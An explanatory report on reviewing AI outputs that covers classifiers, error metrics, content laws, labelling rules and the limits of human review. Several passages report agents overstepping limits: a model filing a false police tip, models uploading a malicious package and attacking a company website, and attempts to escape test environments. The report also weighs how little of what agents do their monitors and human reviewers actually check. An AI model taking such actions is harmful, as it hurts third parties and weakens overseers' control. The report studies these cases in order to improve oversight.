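# Reviewing the outputs of generative and agentic AI: methods for text, images, audio, video and actions, and their limits

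## What it means to review AI outputs, and how errors are counted

Output review means checking what a generative AI system produces against rules set by law or by the operator's own policy. It is done by companies that run chatbots, image generators and AI agents, and by public bodies that use such systems. Most of its methods come from content moderation, the older practice of policing what users post on social media platforms. Unlike social media posts, the material comes from the operator's own system, so the operator has a chance to check it before anybody sees it.

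An output is anything a model produces, whether text, an image, sound, a video, or an action taken through a tool. The EU's AI Act uses the term about as broadly, to cover "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

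A sentence or a picture mostly has no effect until someone reads or looks at it, but an agent's actions may take effect before anyone has read its output. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that other software then executes, for example to fetch a page, run a command or submit a form. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents' actions directly affect their environment and the systems they connect to.

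Text that would be harmless fiction in a chat window can become a false report when a model submits it to a real website, as happened in July 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, the model filled in and submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended action, and calls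 the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. That seems fair here, though the tip didn't reach investigators because of how it was handled at the receiving end.

### Four moments of review

A reviewer can step in before the model generates anything, during generation, after the output is finished but before it is released, or after release. A reviewer who steps in later has more to judge but can prevent less harm by blocking.

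**Before generation**, only the request can be checked. The operator doesn't have to run the model to do this, and it may be enough for requests that nobody should answer, but it is a poor substitute for checking the output. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and obtained 41,944 labelled responses. In their source datasets, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed for 50.5% of pairs. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven, so it is hard to predict from the request alone which model will fail.

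The choice of prompts probably widens that gap. More than four-fifths of the "malicious" prompts were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, and a model can ignore an injection even when no harmful answer was possible. Even so, an operator who blocked every such request would mostly block conversations that would have ended safely.

**During generation**, the reviewer works on unfinished text. Chatbots usually stream their responses, displaying each token (a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it. A classifier can score the text as it grows and cut it off. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such classifier, which receives the user's request first and then, if the conversation proceeds, each new token as it appears.

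The beginning of a response is often ambiguous, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) give the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no forbidden instruction yet but is likely to continue with one. They therefore trained a classifier to forecast how harmful the continuation will be. For each partial response in the training data, they had other models write several possible continuations, scored the harmfulness of each, and taught the classifier to predict the average score. On a benchmark of 813 unsafe responses, the largest version of the classifier flagged the response by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe in 92.6% of cases, flagged it late in 2.5%, and never flagged it in 4.9%.

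Those results are good, but the cases were easy because the unsafe sentence came first in 91% of the examples. *HaloGuard 2.0* warns that in typical test collections nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging the request and ignoring the response. Such a benchmark shows much less clearly how well streaming classifiers handle a response that starts out harmless and becomes harmful halfway through.

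In review **before release**, the operator holds back the whole output until the checks finish. *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page in OpenAI's guardrail documentation, describes this as the default and recommends it where compliance is critical. The user has to wait for the checks. If the operator instead streams the text while the checks run, the user gets it sooner but may briefly see something that breaks the rules.

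For an agent, the corresponding moment is after it writes a tool call and before the call runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a narrow set of events, mainly attempts by a model to probe or escape its testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

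**Afterwards**, the reviewer works from records. For an agent, the record is the transcript, which holds its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Nobody is waiting, so the check can be slow and thorough and cover a lot of material. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which a misconfiguration had let models under test reach the open internet. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and another had attacked a real company's website in four runs. The search let Anthropic find these actions and notify the people affected, but it came too late to stop the models.

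### The reviewers

The simplest way to review an output is to check it against a list of known items. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compares it with the hashes of items that people have already judged to be illegal. The consultancy PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) gives known child abuse images as an example of work that machines can do from end to end. An exact match is very strong evidence, but generative models constantly produce new material that isn't on any list.

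An output classifier is a model that scores how likely an output is to break a given rule. A typical example is OpenAI's moderation service for developers, which accepts text and images but not audio. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, along with a yes-or-no flag. A frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Whether that is a breach depends on whose rules apply, and OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not to block content automatically. The service can also flag a refusal that discusses the harmful thing being refused. It covers the contents of tool calls too, but none of the thirteen categories would obviously fit a politely worded false tip to the police.

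Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the operator blocks or flags an output. A system may have many thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), a streaming classifier for text and images, has separate ones for requests and for responses, and again for text alone and for text with images. Thresholds can also become outdated, and OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

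A judge model is a general language model that an operator prompts to decide whether an output meets a written rule. It usually costs more per output than a small classifier, but the operator can change the rule by editing the prompt, without training anything. Mishra and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge to label their whole collection, asking only whether each response complied with a malicious intent.

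People can also review outputs, but they are slow and can read only a small fraction of what a large service produces. Operators therefore often arrange reviewers in a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. On social media, the first pass is already almost entirely automated. PwC cites an analysis of an EU transparency database in which automated systems made 97% of the detections of possible violations on major platforms.

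People usually set the standard for judging machines, but they don't always agree with one another. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,050 responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. They gave the same label 92.6% of the time, but two people assigning "harmful" at random at those rates would agree on about 78% of responses. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between the two annotators and 0.83 between the judge model and the first annotator, so the judge agreed with the first annotator more than the second annotator did. Between the prompt labels and the response labels in the full collection, kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance.

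### Counting errors

A reviewer can err by flagging an acceptable output or by missing one that breaks a rule. Counting either error requires a reference label for each output, which is the verdict, usually from human experts, used to score the reviewer. Suppose 1,000 outputs have such labels and 50 of them break a rule. A classifier flags 60 outputs, 40 of them correctly.

| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
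|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that break the rule, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking outputs that the classifier flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the classifier flags, 20 out of 950, or 2.1%. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that break the rule, 5% in this example, and does not depend on the classifier. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73 here.

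Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because the same 20 mistakes enter into both. A person reviewing the flagged outputs would find that one in three was fine, so precision is two-thirds. Only about one in fifty users with acceptable outputs would be wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate. Both figures are correct, and a vendor can quote the more flattering one.

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers it, the classifier flags everything it flagged before and more. Recall and the false positive rate can then only rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls.

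Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the measure most people know, but it is a poor one for reviewing AI outputs. Accuracy in the table is 97%, yet a classifier that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same 1,000 outputs, so a product sold as "95% accurate" might catch nothing.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. Mishra and colleagues tested several on 6,998 responses, of which 3.56% were harmful, so that flagging nothing would have been 96.4% accurate. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, had a precision of 17% and a recall of 45% when they used it as it came. That works out to an accuracy of roughly 90%, which is worse than doing nothing, although it found about 111 of some 249 harmful responses. After further training on the researchers' own data, its precision rose to 75% and its recall to 88%, for an accuracy of about 98.5%. Accuracy puts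 this quite useful classifier only two percentage points ahead of one that never flags anything. (The reference labels came from the judge model, so the scores partly measure how well Llama Guard learned to agree with Gemini.)

Breaches on a real service may be much rarer than that. Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day and 0.1% of them break its rules, which makes 10,000 breaches and 9,990,000 acceptable outputs. A classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate but lets all 10,000 breaches through. One that is 95% accurate makes 500,000 mistakes a day, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the 10,000 breaches are among them. A classifier with 80% recall would still miss 2,000 breaches a day. Precision also falls sharply when breaches are this rare, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

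In the example, the 10,000 is given. A real operator knows how many outputs its service produced yesterday but has to estimate how many broke the rules, because an exact count would need a correct verdict on every output.

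## Turning laws and policies into rules that can be applied to an output

Before judging an output, a reviewer needs to know which rules bind the operator. Most laws on online content were written for platforms that host users' posts, and they may not cover a company whose own model generates the content.

### What the laws require, and of whom

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs intermediary services, which include hosting services and search engines. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request, and content moderation as acting against illegal or forbidden information that users provide. A chatbot's answer fits these definitions badly because the user supplied only the prompt. Article 8 also rules out any general obligation to monitor, so the Act doesn't require anyone to check every item.

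The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties for how services moderate content. All but the smallest intermediary services must publish a yearly report on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 17 February 2024. Hosting services must also let anyone report suspected illegal content. If they remove or demote a user's content, or suspend the account, they must give the user reasons, name the legal or contractual ground, and disclose any use of automation.

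Online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months. They may not decide those complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the process. A platform may therefore remove a post automatically, but staff must be involved in rejecting an appeal.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing the risk that the service spreads illegal content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only some of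 its EU users. It is unclear whether the chat function is covered, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The rule on complaints applies to online platforms, so designation as a search engine does not make ChatGPT subject to it.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing them took effect at once and applies to both authentic and synthetic images (IAPP, *Take It Down Act*). The removal duty, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and suggests giving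 each request a tracking number.

Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation and describes the covered platforms as services that provide a forum for user-generated content. An image generator that returns pictures only to the person who asked for them provides no such forum. If its operator adds a public gallery, the 48-hour deadline probably applies to the gallery.

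The UK's Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which users share content. Since March 2025, these services have had to reduce the risk of illegal activity and run systems for removing illegal content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Ofcom, the regulator, considers a chatbot to be in scope only if it provides search, lets users share content or publishes pornography (RPC, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, 2026).

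A gap in UK law became obvious in 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation, open from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, on extending the illegal content duties to more kinds of AI, among them agents and systems that generate pictures, video or sound. The government plans to lay regulations in 2027. Services in scope face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

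The Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides the power to make those regulations. It also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes, and gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the new offences aimed at image generators apply to companies as well as individuals, so they can cover a toolmaker that hosts no content. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records that Ofcom planned to consult by the end of 2026 on how platforms should meet the 48-hour duty. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has also expected certain higher-risk services to detect known intimate images by hash matching or an equally effective method.

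| Duty | Who has it | A provider that only generates content |
|---|---|---|
| Report accuracy and error rates (EU) | Intermediary services, except the smallest | Covered for search; open for chat |
| Give reasons for a restriction (EU) | Hosting services | Only for what it stores for users |
| Don't leave complaints to machines alone (EU) | Online platforms, except the smallest | No |
| Remove intimate images within 48 hours (US) | Platforms for user-generated content | No |
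| Reduce and remove illegal content (UK) | Sharing and search services | Not yet, unless it searches the web |
| Don't make or supply nudification tools (UK) | Individuals and companies | Yes |

Duties to mark content as AI-made are a separate matter, and they do fall on providers.

None of this gives a reviewer a usable test. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the DSA requires "accuracy" without specifying the ground truth, meaning the correct verdicts to measure it against. They suggest interpreting it as precision and recall, but calculating those also requires correct verdicts. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that an automated system's own records cannot reveal its mistakes, so a human has to judge whether its decisions were correct. Reviewers need a written rule to make these judgments consistently with one another.

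### Writing the rule

An operator that wants to stop an image generator from producing sexual images of real people might first draft a rule that follows the law closely: "No intimate images of real people without their consent." Reviewers can't apply this rule, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented, and the user who requested it isn't a reliable source. A platform that handles removal requests can judge consent more easily, because the person shown, or someone acting for them, has usually come forward.

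The operator therefore drops consent and forbids such images altogether. This makes the rule stricter than the law. The service will refuse some people who want pictures of themselves, and the operator should own that as a policy choice. The second draft defines a breach as an image that meets all of these conditions:

1. It could pass for a photograph or a frame from a film.
2. The face, the prompt, a caption or an uploaded picture identifies a real person.
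3. It shows that person naked, in a sexual act or in a sexual pose.

The second condition also means that reviewers have to see the prompt as well as the image, because the image alone may not show that the woman in it is a user's colleague.

Exceptions come next, and they must be as easy to check as the conditions. An exception for "artistic merit" would reopen every argument. One for "ordinary swimwear or sportswear, in a place where people wear it" is much better, though reviewers will still argue about some poses. An anatomical drawing needs no exception because it doesn't identify anyone.

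How an operator responds to a violation depends on its severity. The operator might put sexual acts and exposed genitals in grade 3, other nudity in grade 2 and clothed sexual poses in grade 1. It could then block grades 2 and 3 automatically, have a person look at the accounts behind grade 3 outputs, and send grade 1 outputs to a reviewer before release. If the person shown appears to be under 18, the operator follows its procedure for child abuse material instead of using these grades.

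Then come borderline examples, each with a verdict and a reason, because the reason helps with the next case that nobody foresaw.

| Image | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named politician in swimwear on a beach | Acceptable | Falls under the exception |
| Photorealistic nude; the prompt names nobody, but the face resembles an actor | Breach, grade 2 | The face identifies a real person |
| Nude of a living singer in the style of an oil painting | Acceptable under this rule | Could not pass for a photograph |
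| Nude version of an uploaded photo that the user describes as their own | Breach, grade 2 | Consent plays no part in the rule |
| Smears and broken lettering, from a sexual prompt about a named person | Cannot be judged | Shows no recognisable person |

Leaving out the last verdict can distort a comparison between models. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven image models 50 unsafe prompts, with ten images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80% of the time, and the classifier they used labelled 99.4% of all the damaged images as safe. A model can thus get a good safety score because it failed to draw what the user wanted, and its next version may succeed.

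### Testing the rule on people

The operator now needs a trial set. On the imagined service, where 0.1% of outputs break the rules, a random sample of 200 images would have about an 82% chance of containing no breaches. So the operator collects images that classifiers flagged or users reported, and adds near misses. Two or more people then label the set without conferring. Suppose two of them, Ana and Ben, label 200 images as follows.

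| | Ben: breach | Ben: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: breach | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana: acceptable | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 170 images, or 85%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Ana marks 30% of the images as breaches and Ben marks 25%. If they assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would choose "breach" for 7.5% of images (0.30 × 0.25) and "acceptable" for 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), for a total of 60% agreement.

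Kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Ana and Ben's agreement exceeded chance by 25 percentage points, out of a possible 40. For larger groups, statisticians use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. For severity grades, a weighted kappa counts confusing grades 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than confusing grades 1 and 3.

The 30 disputed images are more useful than the kappa because they show which words in the rule the labellers applied differently. Suppose 20 of them show a face that one labeller recognised and the other didn't. The operator could delete "the face" from the second condition, so that only a prompt, caption or uploaded picture can identify someone. Ana and Ben then label 200 new images, because they might remember the discussion of the old ones. If they now agree on 190, with Ana marking 28% as breaches and Ben 29%, kappa rises to 0.88.

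This change may well be a mistake, although it looks like progress. The new wording lets through a convincing nude of a famous actor as long as the user avoids the name, and users will work this out quickly. Reviewers can agree on how to apply a rule that misses what the operator set out to catch, and the easiest way to raise kappa is to cut out the hard part of the rule. It might be better to keep the face as a criterion and give reviewers a tool for looking faces up.

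### Why some categories get more agreement

People tend to agree about what is visible in the output, such as whether a person in a photograph is naked. They agree less when the judgement depends on intent, background knowledge or the meaning of a word like "disturbing". Leng and colleagues sorted unsafe images into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hate-related and political. With a page of instructions, two labellers could probably agree on most sexually explicit images, but for the political category they would first have to agree on what makes a political image unsafe.

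Hateful content often depends on knowledge that labellers may lack. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment from CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A labeller could object to that video without knowing the code, but would need to know it to recognise the same emoji as hateful under a harmless picture. Listing known codes among the borderline examples helps, but the list won't cover new ones that people invent.

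Raw percentages hide such differences, especially when a category is rare. Two labellers might agree on 960 of 1,000 images in each of two categories. In the first, both mark 480 images as breaches, and each marks another 20 that the other accepts. Kappa is 0.92. In the second, they again disagree on 40 images, 20 each way, but both mark only 10. Kappa is 0.31, and for every image that both mark as a breach, there are four that only one of them marks. Reporting "96% agreement" for both categories would be accurate but would hide how often the labellers disagree about breaches in the second. Kappa depends so much on how common breaches are in the set that comparing kappas from sets with very different mixes is also risky.

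### What disagreement does to a score

If we score Ben as a classifier against Ana's verdicts, his recall is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and his precision is 80%. If we score Ana against Ben's verdicts instead, her recall is 80% and her precision is 67%, though neither of them has become better or worse at the job. A classifier that matched Ana perfectly would score 100% against her labels and still contradict Ben on 30 images, so its score would only show that it had learned to judge as Ana does.

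The same arithmetic can be applied to real labels from Mishra and colleagues' two annotators. Their counts imply that the second annotator found only about 93 of the 161 responses that the first called harmful, or 58%. That is well below the retrained Llama Guard 3's 88% recall against the judge model's labels. This doesn't show that the classifier is better than a human, because the two figures come from different sets of responses and each measures only agreement with another labeler.

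A few wrong labels do more damage when breaches are rare. If human labellers on the imagined service caught every true breach but wrongly marked one acceptable output in 1,000, a random sample would contain about as many false breaches as true ones. A flawless classifier scored against those labels would appear to have about 50% recall, and the operator would spend months trying to fix it when the labels were at fault. Few outputs would be labelled as breaches, so having a second person check each of them would remove most of this error with little work.

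### One verdict or all the votes

With three labellers, the usual way to get a single reference label is to take the majority. This works well against careless mistakes. If each labeller independently errs on 10% of images, the majority errs on only 2.8%. But mistakes that come from shared ignorance aren't independent. When two of the three labellers don't know what the juice box means, the majority label is wrong and the third labeller's correct label is dropped from the record.

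Discussion can fix that, since the person who knows can tell the others. Leng and colleagues used it for a different question. Two annotators separately labelled the apparent gender of people in 500 generated images, then talked through their differences. But discussion also produces a single label, which is sometimes the choice of the more stubborn person.

The alternative is to keep every vote. An image with two votes out of three for a breach then counts as contested, and the operator can report a classifier's recall separately for unanimous and contested breaches. A classifier that misses unanimous breaches has a serious fault, but if it misses only contested ones, the problem may be the rule. Someone still has to decide what to do with each contested image. Keeping the votes for measurement and using an adjudicated verdict for action seems clearly better than discarding the votes, which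 cost almost nothing to store.

### Can "unlawful" be a label at all?

A lawyer might object that all this measures the wrong thing, because whether an output is unlawful isn't a property of the output. The objection has good legal support. The Council of the EU's text of the DSA defines illegal content as anything that doesn't comply with EU law, or with any member state's law that is compatible with EU law, so the same picture can be legal in one country and illegal in another. Its legality may also depend on facts outside the picture, such as consent or what the publisher knew. A host that restricts content as illegal has to name the legal ground and explain why it applies, and a ticked box doesn't provide that explanation. Two competent lawyers may also disagree without either being careless, but kappa treats their disagreement the same way as an accidental click.

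The usual reply is that a label such as "Meets all three conditions, grade 2" only sorts images for someone who can make the legal decision. The DSA similarly separates clear cases from those that need detailed legal analysis. A user's notice counts as giving a host actual knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent provider could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The host then has to act quickly to keep its protection from liability.

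The reply is sound as long as someone makes the legal decision. With 10,000 breaches a day, the service will block nearly all of the images automatically, without a lawyer seeing them, so a label meant only to sort the cases will end up deciding them. The operator would do better to tell the user only that the image broke a published rule about pictures of real people, which is true and which trained reviewers can check. In its records, it can keep "breaks the rule" and "unlawful" as separate fields and let only a lawyer fill in the second. Any error rate it reports for its classifier then applies only to the first field.

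## How much can be reviewed, and by whom

The operator has to apply its rule to every output, which human reviewers can't do alone. A trained reviewer might need 30 seconds to judge a short text or an image. Reviewing the imagined service's 10 million outputs a day would then take about 83,000 hours, or some 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts. If each person works five days out of seven, the operator needs to employ about 14,600 people, and twice as many if it wants two independent verdicts on each output.

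If a classifier flags 1% of the outputs and people read only those, about 104 people are enough. They will spend most of their time on acceptable outputs, because at most 10,000 of the day's 100,000 flagged outputs can be breaches. Nobody reads the other 9.9 million outputs, which include every breach that the classifier missed.

### Long outputs

Thirty seconds per review is a reasonable guess only for short outputs. Listening to an hour of audio at normal speed takes 120 times as long.

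Agents' transcripts can be far harder to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Apollo Research, describes an extreme case. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. If all the agents worked the whole time, each produced about 148,000 tokens an hour. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly eight hours to read one hour of one agent's work, and about 31 hours to read a four-hour run.

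| What people read each day | Time per item | Hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million outputs, if short | 30 seconds | 83,000 | 10,400 |
| The flagged 1%, if short | 30 seconds | 830 | 104 |
| The flagged 1%, if each is an hour of audio | 1 hour | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| 10,000 four-hour agent runs | 31 hours | 310,000 | 39,000 |

Ten thousand agent runs would thus need almost four times as many readers as 10 million short outputs. An ordinary coding agent probably writes less per hour than these agents did, because it spends some time waiting for tests. Practised readers also skip a lot, but even a tenth of 39,000 people is more than most operators could hire.

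When a run is too long to review in full, people usually have another model summarise it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on a document that Anthropic published in August, describes people looking at progress scores, passed tests and model-written summaries instead of watching the work itself. A reviewer who reads only a summary will miss anything it leaves out.

### How much people read at AI companies

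AI companies use large numbers of agents internally, and people read very little of what those agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculated the share from figures the companies published voluntarily. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand on its most-used internal platform, or roughly 100,000 a week. The platform must therefore produce some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and one in every one to two million overall. At that rate, people at the imagined service would read five to ten outputs a day, which one person could do in five minutes.

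This estimate takes the number of flags from an Anthropic paper on measuring the pace of AI development and the 50 human reviews from Anthropic's August risk report, so the two numbers may not cover exactly the same period or monitors. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which also takes the figure of 50 from the risk report, a second automated stage filters out false positives before researchers read what is left, and the monitoring did not cover all agent use. Even if any mismatch between the two Anthropic documents threw the estimate off by a factor of 100, people would be reading at most one transcript in 10,000.

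Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI sent between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding runs to review. At that rate, the imagined service would send people 100 to 1,000 outputs a day, which is at most a day's work for one reviewer. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies, even though OpenAI's review looks much more thorough than Anthropic's, because the companies may count runs differently and "escalated for review" leaves unclear how closely anyone looked.

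If the automated stages work well, the 50 transcripts may be the right ones to review, even though they are a tiny share of the total. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how reliably the human reviewers catch problems. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The US Transportation Security Administration does measure how reliable its airport screeners are, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds and recording how often the screeners spot them.

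Small teams are also easily overwhelmed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and the reviewers kept to 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear them. They would surely speed up in an emergency, but no one knows by how much. Reviewing a flag quickly also does not guarantee a quick response. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

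When a company searches its old records, machines do nearly all the reading. Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet covered 481 million transcripts. People would have needed about 4 million hours to read them, even at an unrealistically fast 30 seconds each. One of the four incidents dated from January, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic did not discover it until August.

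Smaller collections are also too large for people to check in full. Anthropic ran 133 million conversations with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take people about 1.1 million hours.

### Where to spend the hours

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends checking each kind of problem with the simplest mechanism that can do so. Software can match a known image or run a test, so people should spend their time on questions that need judgment. There will usually be more of these questions than people can answer, so the operator has to choose which to leave unanswered.

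Most operators would start with the most severe cases. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that people will keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Under the image rule in the previous section, reviewers would check suspected grade 3 images first. But a classifier usually assigns the grade, and if it mistakes a grade 3 image for grade 1, the image goes to the back of the queue and may never be reviewed. Mild breaches also wait there, and a few thousand of them can add up to a serious problem.

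Another option is to review the outputs the classifier is least certain about, whose scores are close to the threshold. Human review is most likely to change the decision on these outputs, so this uses reviewers' time well. But this method misses the classifier's confident mistakes. A classifier that hasn't learned what the juice box emoji means will give a low score to a hateful picture that uses it, and no reviewer will see the picture.

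Reach is a sensible criterion for choosing which public posts to review first, since a fake video with a million viewers can do more damage than one with ten. It works poorly for chatbots because nearly all their answers have a single reader, and an operator who ranked by audience would put a private conversation about suicide at the bottom of the list. For agents, the number of people or systems an action affects might be a better guide than the number who see it, but the operator has to estimate that number before anything has visibly gone wrong.

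Operators can also use complaints to decide what to review. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked the company to prioritise AI content when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Appeals are useful for finding wrongful blocks, because the person affected has a reason to write in, but they are nearly useless for finding harmful outputs that the user wanted. Somebody who asks for bomb-making instructions and gets them won't report the chatbot, and a woman whose colleague has generated a nude image of her may never learn that it exists.

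Random sampling gives every output the same chance of review, but it finds breaches slowly. A reviewer on the imagined service reads 960 outputs in a shift. If those are drawn at random, about one will break the rules, compared with about 77 if they are drawn from the 1% flagged by a classifier with 80% recall. A random sample this small will almost never include a rare problem. If a problem occurs ten times a day, one reviewer would see it about once in four years. I still wouldn't cut the random share to zero to catch a few more breaches, because random audits show an operator what its other methods miss.

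### Meta's move from people to AI

Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with AI, and the company and some of its employees disagree about how well that works. Most of the posts being reviewed come from users, not Meta's own models, but an AI company has to make the same comparison between human and machine judgment.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied its moderators. In Meta's early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. Meta also said the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people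 online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. It said it would deploy them only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods.

AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes the 90% as a share of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, rather than a share of staff. The roughly 8,000 jobs Meta cut in the spring were not all moderators' jobs. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) gives the cuts as 10% of the whole company's workforce.

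Meta defends its new moderation systems mainly with two figures. In a November statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the company said its latest tests show that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and find 10% more violations. A Meta spokesman had given the same figures in July, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, so the tests may not be very recent.

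According to Harrison Dupré, employees who spoke to the Guardian in November described "a mess". They said the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee kept trying to contact teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. Users whose posts or accounts Meta has wrongly removed find it harder than before to reach anyone who can help.

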